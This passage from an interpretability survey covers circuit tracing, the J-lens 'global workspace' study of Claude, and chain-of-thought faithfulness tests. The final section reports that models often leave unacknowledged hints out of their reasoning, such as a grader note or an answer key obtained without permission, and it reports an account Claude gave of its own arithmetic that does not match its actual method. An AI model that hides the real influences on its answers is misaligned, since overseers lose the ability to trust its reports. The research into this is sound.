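The labels give rough centres of broad ranges, so they do not add up exactly. An estimate that is right to within about five is still enough to pick out 95, because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision, which helps to narrow the range.

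The middle row has to exist for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If f(a, b) is that sum for the numbers a and b, measured from the threshold, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would make the left side positive, so it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. One step therefore cannot recognise all the pairs with a given sum and no others. The model first uses features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "6 plus 9", and a later step combines the entries that give the same result.

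Several interventions tested these paths:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens and the estimate near 92 mostly survives. The model answers 98 |
| Suppress "ends in 9" | The model answers 91 |
| Suppress the rough size of either number | The later steps of the size path weaken, and the last-digit path does not |
| Suppress "6 plus 9" | The probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |
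| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" while the model completes a journal citation | The predicted year changes from 1995 to 1998 |

The journal in the last row is *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. The model seems to calculate the year by adding 36 to 59. This row is the best evidence for the last-digit path, because the researchers swapped one table entry for another and got the digit that the new entry predicts. The answer 98 also looks as if the model had added 9 to 9, but by the same reasoning the second change should have given 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from those numbers.

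The evidence for the size path is less direct. Suppressing its early features weakened its later ones, as the graph predicted. The wrong answers 98 and 91 also still had a 9 in the tens place, so something other than the last-digit path must have supplied it.

The model's explanation was that it had used the school method. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 in the conversation containing this explanation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made the model switch methods. Part of the explanation fits the graph, since the model did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but the graph has no step for carrying the 1. A step missing from an incomplete graph would be weak evidence on its own, but the interventions are also evidence that the tens digit came from another source.

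It is still most likely that the model learned the account by imitating human text, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest. Its training data presumably contain many worked sums that describe carrying, so imitation would lead it to describe carrying whatever method it used. If the account came from faulty introspection, it would more likely be a garbled description of the two paths than a description of the textbook method.

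This is still an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced its answer, not how it produced its explanation. Researchers could test it directly by training a model on texts that teach another method, such as adding 60 and subtracting 1. If the model then described that method while its paths for addition stayed the same, the case for imitation would be much stronger.

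Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account of the addition itself. They argue that GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by something like turning a dial. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, turning six steps from 0 and then nine more ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show roughly the same method at high and low precision, although some, such as one for sums that begin with 95, do not fit a dial. The two studies examined different models and may partly be describing the same computation in different terms.

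### A hidden step between Dallas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and capitals with Austin. Either would produce the same answer, so we can't tell which happened from its answer to this prompt.

The attribution graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from the word "capital" to features that promote the name of a capital. Both paths led to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

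They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer, so this is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital.

The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step path. Those links may be partly an artifact of the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a small network with a known computation, a cross-layer transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. This matched the network's behaviour but hid the real path. The usual penalty on active features encouraged the error.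 Such an error would tend to hide a Texas step rather than invent one, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the two-step path.

### Prompts and interventions that mislead

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that prove only that such mechanisms exist. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that each graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

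Many of the failures involve attention. The graph shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. It correctly chose (B), 1945, but the graph showed only that the model had picked up a signal marking B as correct, not how it had recognised the right date. On another prompt, a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the important nodes were error terms.

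Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate, as seemed to happen in monkeys after researchers silenced LIP. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A component that normally adds 10 points to a logit would then seem to add only 3. They argue that researchers can usually still detect an important component because the compensation is incomplete.

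An intervention can also push activations outside their normal range. *reward-lens* (2026) warns that this is a particular risk with zero ablation. Zhang and Nanda found signs of it when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to a word's vector. In one model, the noise made certain MLPs look two to five times as important for recalling facts as they did when the landmark in the prompt was replaced with another. In another model, the noise made a normally helpful attention head look harmful, apparently because it disrupted the head's usual pattern. They recommend replacing the word with a similar one instead, which keeps both prompts ordinary.

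### Several explanations that fit

A more basic objection is that an explanation can pass every test while rival explanations pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". One way to compute this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that could compute the function by itself.

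The researchers found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent ways to interpret a single circuit. They also tested candidate algorithms by checking whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as making the matching change in the network. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and the same algorithm could fit in several places in the network. This resembles Anderson's argument about mental images, except that here the researchers could already record and alter everything. Rival explanations are easy to find in this example, however, because a function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases to match.

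In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. Yavuz followed this up by looking for a similar effect in three smaller models, with one to two billion parameters. For each of a set of similar questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a question about the first step alone. The table counts a shift whenever the model came to prefer the intermediate step to the right answer.

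| Model | Questions shifted by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that was enough | Shifted questions where two separate subsets were each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Changing random neurons never shifted an answer. But inserting activations from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the network's preference for the right answer, so some of the effect came from disruption rather than a specific push towards the intermediate step.

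These subsets are compatible with a single two-step algorithm, but they make it hard to say that a particular group of neurons is *the* circuit. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, which suggests that many of them shift the output in the same direction and that any few strong ones can change it. Separate subsets were also more common where the model's initial preference was weak, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data. The networks in Méloux and colleagues' study are more troubling because there the algorithms themselves differed.

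One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask only whether an explanation predicts what the network will do or lets them control it. By that standard, the California swap succeeds even if another description of the circuit would also have predicted "Sacramento". They also mention requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, which would eliminate some competing explanations.

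The pragmatic reply is weaker when the goal is to predict what a model will do in new situations, because two explanations that give the same predictions for every tested prompt may give different predictions for the next one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis, and reports that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. Two auditors who relied on different circuits could therefore reach different conclusions.

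### Circuit tracing since March 2025

Researchers outside the company that introduced the method now use it too. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, and anyone can compute and test graphs with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Outsiders can therefore check a published circuit on an open model, but not on Claude, because its weights are private.

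Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) produced graphs for a model that takes both images and text, though human experts still derived the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms, and the model still produced broadly the same pictures. This is a harder test than matching an output using error terms, but it does not show that the original and modified models produce the pictures in the same way.

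The replacement models have improved a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its new design, compared with 0.577 for a standard one with the same number of active features. This score is roughly the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input words without reaching an error term. More than a third of the influence still passes through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

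Some researchers now avoid using a replacement model. Yavuz describes work by Arora and colleagues, who traced circuits through a model's own neurons on questions about cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, and altering these neurons could change the answer. Because the neurons are part of the original model, this approach has no reconstruction errors to account for what features miss. Researchers must still decide which neurons belong to the circuit, and Yavuz's tests of every subset show that many different choices can be defensible.

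## Finding which internal states a system can report

Circuit tracing can reveal a method that a model misdescribes, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, but it does not show which steps the model could have reported. To find out, an investigator has to compare states that a system can report with states that affect its behaviour but do not appear in its reports.

Much of this research starts from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces or controlling movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. The global workspace is a limited store whose contents are available to all of them at once. Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that people can report these contents because the processors that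 produce speech receive them. States outside the workspace can still influence behaviour, as when hidden arrows affect people's responses in priming experiments.

Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long connections. These neurons are found throughout the brain but are most common in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. If they are right, a particular pattern of brain activity should appear when a stimulus becomes reportable.

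### Comparing reported and unreported trials

The usual test keeps the stimulus the same and lets the person's report vary:

1. Adjust a stimulus, such as a vowel played in noise, until the person reports hearing it about half the time.
2. Play it many times at exactly that level, mixed with trials that contain only noise.
3. After each trial, ask her whether she heard a vowel.
4. Sort the trials that contained the vowel by her answers, and compare her brain activity in the two groups.

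The vowel is the same in both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The workspace theory predicts that early activity will be similar in both. About 250 ms after the stimulus, it predicts that activity on reported trials will suddenly strengthen and spread to many areas, while activity on unreported trials will die away. Supporters call this spread "ignition".

Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene found such a pattern in 2007 by flashing digits and varying the delay before a mask. Early brain activity grew steadily as the delay increased, but activity after about 270 ms rose much more abruptly, around the delay at which people began to report the digits.

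Ignition also predicts that responses to a stimulus at threshold will fall into two clusters, one strong and one weak, with few in between. Researchers have to look at single trials to see this, because averaging the two clusters produces what looks like a moderate response.

Other explanations remain possible even when the stimulus is kept constant. A moment of better attention could both increase brain activity and make a report more likely. A cautious participant may say she heard nothing when she heard something faint. Phillips suggested a similar explanation for blindsight.

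### Activity caused by the report

A participant who hears the vowel also has to judge it, remember her judgment and prepare her answer, and these steps can produce late activity in the prefrontal cortex. The contrast may therefore show the effects of reporting a sound rather than what made it reportable.

Some experiments avoid this problem by not asking for a report. In 2012 Michael Pitts and colleagues studied people who had noticed squares in the background of a display but were doing another task. The squares did not produce the P3b, a late electrical wave that many researchers had regarded as a sign of ignition. The wave appeared only when people had to respond to the squares.

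Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed a different moving pattern to each eye, which makes people see the patterns alternately. They could tell which pattern a person was seeing from her eye movements and pupil size. Frontal areas responded to each switch when people reported it, but not when they only watched. Visual and parietal areas responded in both cases.

Claire Sergent and colleagues (2021) obtained a result more favourable to the workspace theory. They played sounds near the threshold of hearing to people who had no task. The electrical response still split between 250 and 300 ms after the sound, with sustained late activity on only some trials. When the researchers occasionally stopped to ask what people had been hearing, this activity predicted the answers.

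The philosopher Ned Block points out that people who don't have to report a stimulus may still think about it, so late activity without a report could come from those thoughts. Even so, the experiments suggest that much of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from the task, but that the division into two outcomes did not.

### A test between two theories

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment designed with supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a property of a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance which results would count against their theories. The consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects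 and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what people see? | Prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | Posterior cortex is enough | Frontal activity carried the category of the image but not its orientation. Posterior activity carried both |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the image | Some posterior activity lasted as long as the image. There was little sign of a frontal burst when it disappeared |
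| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Posterior areas, for as long as the image lasts | Frontal and visual areas did. Posterior areas did not stay synchronised |

Each theory therefore failed an important prediction. Supporters of the workspace theory can reply that participants may not have attended to the image's disappearance, but these supporters had agreed to the prediction beforehand. The experiment also tested only where and when the brain represents things people see. Every image was plainly visible, so the results provide little evidence about what separates things people can report from things they miss.

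### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can look for reportable states in a language model by calculating which activations would tend to make it output a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The paper comes from Anthropic and mainly concerns its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

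A small change to the residual stream at one position affects the final layer at that position and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer for a small change in one number at the earlier layer. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t)

over 1,000 passages of text, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

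token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, either next or later.

Averaging an activation's effect over many contexts separates what it generally disposes the model to say from what it does in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening a certain direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and of "France" by 1 in a prompt about capitals. In each of four prompts about other subjects, it raises "France" by 1 and leaves "Paris" unchanged. The average increase over all five prompts is 1 for "France" and 0.6 for "Paris", so the direction generally favors "France", although the first prompt alone would suggest that it stands for Paris.

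An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the model's last step directly to an earlier activation. It works nearly as well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently.

### How the J-space is defined

At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. To get a useful boundary, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many vectors a combination may use. The J-space is the set of all points of the form

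c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where the v's are J-lens vectors, none of the c's is negative, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point of this form, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches the number of vectors that are active at a typical position. These account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

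The lens finds directions that promote words, so it is no surprise that those directions affect what the model says. A better test is whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept can do the same. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To change the answer, they exchanged the amounts of two vectors in the residual stream:

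new h = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

If v₁ stands for soccer and v₂ for rugby, the swap turns an activation with 5 units of soccer and 1 of rugby into one with 1 unit of soccer and 5 of rugby. After this swap, Claude's answer changed from "Soccer" to "Rugby".

They then built a separate vector for each concept by recording how the model responded to requests such as "Tell me about rugby". Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical vector lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. They had scaled both changes to the same size, so the strength of the intervention did not cause the difference. The effect of the remainder disappeared when they stopped it from altering the J-space in later layers. This is good evidence that the J-space has a special role in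 what the model reports, though not that it contains everything the model can report.

### Silent arithmetic and other hidden steps

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave words such as "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave the next piece of "crookedly". Claude's output contained only the copied sentence.

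This control over the J-space is imperfect. Telling Claude to ignore a concept made it appear in the J-space more often than not mentioning the concept at all, and mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling Claude to concentrate on it. But mentioning a concept cannot explain the nine and the seven, because neither number was in the prompt.

The model also uses steps that the lens finds. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

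The spider vector might contain some of the answer, 8. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. This worked only in later layers than swapping the animals did, with a typical gap of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the answer.

A reportable state should also be available for many purposes. The researchers tested this by making the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the single-token vectors don't capture.

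### Information the model uses without the J-space

The clearest evidence of a boundary comes from giving the model the same information and changing only the task. Claude read short passages in languages such as Spanish, followed by different questions. Throughout the question, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for Spanish with the one for French.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
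|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so a concept's presence there does not mean that the task depends on it. Claude could have kept writing Spanish by using the passage itself, which the swap did not change. But it could also have used the passage to name the language, and in that task its answer changed to match the swap.

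Which internal states a model can report depends on the task, as character counts show. A model must track how many characters a line contains to break it at the right width. When Claude simply continued a passage with line breaks, no counts appeared in the J-space. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46", and number words appeared in the J-space. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one.

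The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. The two answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, since the swap had little to exchange if the counts were not in the J-space. Claude could break lines correctly with no count visible there, which is stronger evidence, provided the lens did not miss a count in another form. The same was true across eleven passages.

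### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would impair its reasoning without directly affecting its output. When they removed vectors across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal changed the model's predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text, and the model could still write fluently.

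In tests on 14 tasks, Claude without an intact J-space classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, at analogies, translation, summaries and two-step questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold every intermediate result internally.

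As with a single brain-damaged patient, the pattern may only reflect differences in task difficulty, because the model's ability to generate an answer may be easier to disrupt than its ability to choose one. This objection applies less to the language experiment, because naming the language of a passage is easy.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a further test based on Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion instructions. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the implied country (inclusion) or a different one (exclusion). Removing the France vector from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France under the inclusion instruction, but Claude wrongly named France about five times as often under the exclusion instruction. Removing the vector from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France"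 under both instructions. The earlier representation seems to help the model avoid giving an obvious answer.

### Ignition, capacity and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space findings a landmark, but they compare the J-space with the brain's workspace on three points where the likeness is incomplete. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors for two countries:

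mixed input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from B to A. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, activations stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. The J-lens cannot have created this effect because the measurement did not use it. The switch resembles ignition, but a sharp choice between two interpretations differs from a faint stimulus either entering the workspace or not. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed testing whether a faint stimulus enters the workspace by using images of varying contrast.

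Their second concern was capacity, because about 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But several vectors may describe one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were in the J-space after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space seems to have represented the category rather than 80 separate memories. The model also performed somewhat worse when asked to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, as expected if its capacity is limited.

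The third difference is recurrence. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, but information passes through a transformer's layers in only one direction. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers may partly substitute for successive moments in the brain, and that a model can use its earlier output as it generates more text. They still think the model lacks the spontaneous activity that continues in a resting brain.

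### A set of states or a single workspace

Anthropic published two other invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, competing to enter it and influencing what enters next. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace as described in theories of the brain, meaning that it connects specialised modules and sends them all the same information.

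Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive. Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space information between positions, but their average performance does not show that they carry all of it, or carry it accurately. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have not found clearly separate modules. Butlin and colleagues also stress that the model's real workspace, if it has one, may differ from the J-space. If it does, a count of active tokens could overestimate or underestimate the workspace's capacity.

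Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete for similar reasons. It has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" does not show how the concepts are related. Some readings make no sense, including almost all of those from the first third of the model. The researchers cannot tell whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lens fails to read them. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

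### A partial replication

The other response came from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally. He and two students used an advance draft of the paper to build a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short passages.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak effect in the expected direction |
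| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct groups of layers | Similar groups, but less clearly separated |
| Finding and swapping hidden steps between languages | Successful |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the hidden step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the central findings replicated and says that the failures may come from mistakes or from Qwen's weaker abilities. The results on factual questions leave some doubt, because France and Paris may share a general "Frenchness", which the model combines with a request for a capital to get Paris. Swapping France for China would then change the answer even if the model never identified the country in a separate step. This is unlikely in Claude, where there is evidence that the hidden step comes before the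 answer, but the Qwen results did not rule it out. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. Testing harder ones on several open models could show whether the result depends on the model or on the questions.

### Availability for report and conscious experience

The experiments on Claude examine which states are available for report and reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache consider the two questions more closely related, because in their theory being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain, partly because experience may require a living body or some other condition that brains meet and language models do not.

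Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't resolve the disagreement. When the researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude described its stream of consciousness in more mechanical language, while random changes of the same size had little effect. But its descriptions of other people's experiences lost their feeling in the same way. Asked to imagine someone who had just opened a letter from a long-lost acquaintance, it wrote something closer to a log of events. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, which Claude could do whether or not it had experiences itself.

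## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A model reads this text, known as a chain of thought, while it produces the answer. The text can therefore affect the answer, unlike Claude's description of how it had added 36 and 59, which Claude gave afterward. A chain of thought can still leave out something that influenced the answer. An experimenter can test for this by deliberately introducing an influence and checking whether it appears in the text.

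### The hint test

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask each question again in a new conversation, with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer. The hint might be that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Count the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Ask the questions once more without the hint, count the switches to that same answer, and subtract them.
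5. Read the reasoning behind the switches in step 3, and count how often it mentions the hint as an influence.

Suppose that a model switches to the hinted answer on 120 of 500 questions, and that it makes the same switch on 20 questions in the plain rerun. The hint therefore caused about 100 of the 120 switches, and about 20 would have happened anyway, but the experimenter can't tell which. The reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of the 120 cases, or 37.5%. If none of the 20 switches that would have happened anyway mention the hint, the rate for switches that the hint caused is 45 out of 100. If all 20 mention it, the rate is 25 out of 100.

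Rerunning the same prompt matters because a program usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model retried a set of problems it had first answered wrongly and solved 59% of them with the prompt unchanged.

The choice of questions can also reduce accidental switches. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an error the model would have made anyway. The questions are open-ended because a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

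### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

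Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched their answers 10,276 times in response to the five kinds that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case relied on the hint. By that standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

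A second method searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table compares the two methods.

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the model supposedly gave before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
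| A note about the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ by more than 40 percentage points for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Many chains of thought presumably mention that opinion but present the answer as the model's own conclusion. Whether this counts as acknowledging the hint depends on the standard used, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

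The study also did not rerun identical prompts to check for random changes in the answers. The models were set to choose the most probable token each time, which should have prevented most such changes. But adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, so a control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would have shown how often this happened.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of the mentions.

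All these hints pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how often models usually acknowledge hints. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Using a hint and admitting it

A high rate of acknowledgment does not mean that a model is rarely influenced in secret. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore measures two rates and combines them:

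unrecorded influence = F × (1 − R)

Here F is the share of the model's answers that follow a preference mentioned in the prompt, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. Suppose F is 10% and R is 40% for one model, while F is 50% and R is 80% for another. The second model's reasoning records the decision more often, but 10% of all its answers follow the preference without recording the decision, compared with 6% for the first model.

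Making a model mention hints more often does not necessarily make its account more accurate. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) added a direction to models' activations to encourage such mentions, and warns that a model might then cite a hint that played no part in its answer. In the model that changed most, Gemma-3 12B, mentions rose from 47% to 54%. Its overall use of hints hardly changed, but its use of hints without mentioning them fell from 48% to 42%, which suggests that at least some of the new mentions were true.

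Comparable figures for the most capable commercial models are harder to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness differently, while Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover the subject systematically.

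### What an omission does not show

A chain of thought that omits an influential hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still have helped produce the answer. The hint might lead the model to look for arguments in favour of B, and the arguments it writes might then lead it to choose B. The position of the stockings may have influenced shoppers in the same indirect way.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test. They found that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the test counted as faithful by other measures. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning never mentioned the hint.

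An experimenter can distinguish this route from a direct effect by swapping chains of thought between runs. The percentages in the table are invented and show how often the model gives the hinted answer.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 5% | 65% |
| Prompt with the hint | 15% | 75% |

The hint raises the rate by 70 percentage points, from 5% to 75%. Without the hint, pasting in the reasoning that the model wrote with it raises the rate by 60 points. Adding the hint while keeping that reasoning the same raises it by only 10 more. In this example the reasoning strongly affects the answer, although it would fail the hint test if it never mentioned the hint.

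Zaman and Srivastava also found that models allowed to reason at greater length mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They suggest that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the Anthropic study the chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

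Other tests change the reasoning directly. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues used three kinds of change on Claude models:

- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. If it gives the same answer after three steps as after ten, the last seven probably made little difference.
- They inserted a mistake. If a step now gives 6 + 9 as 14 and the final answer changes to match, the model was using that step.
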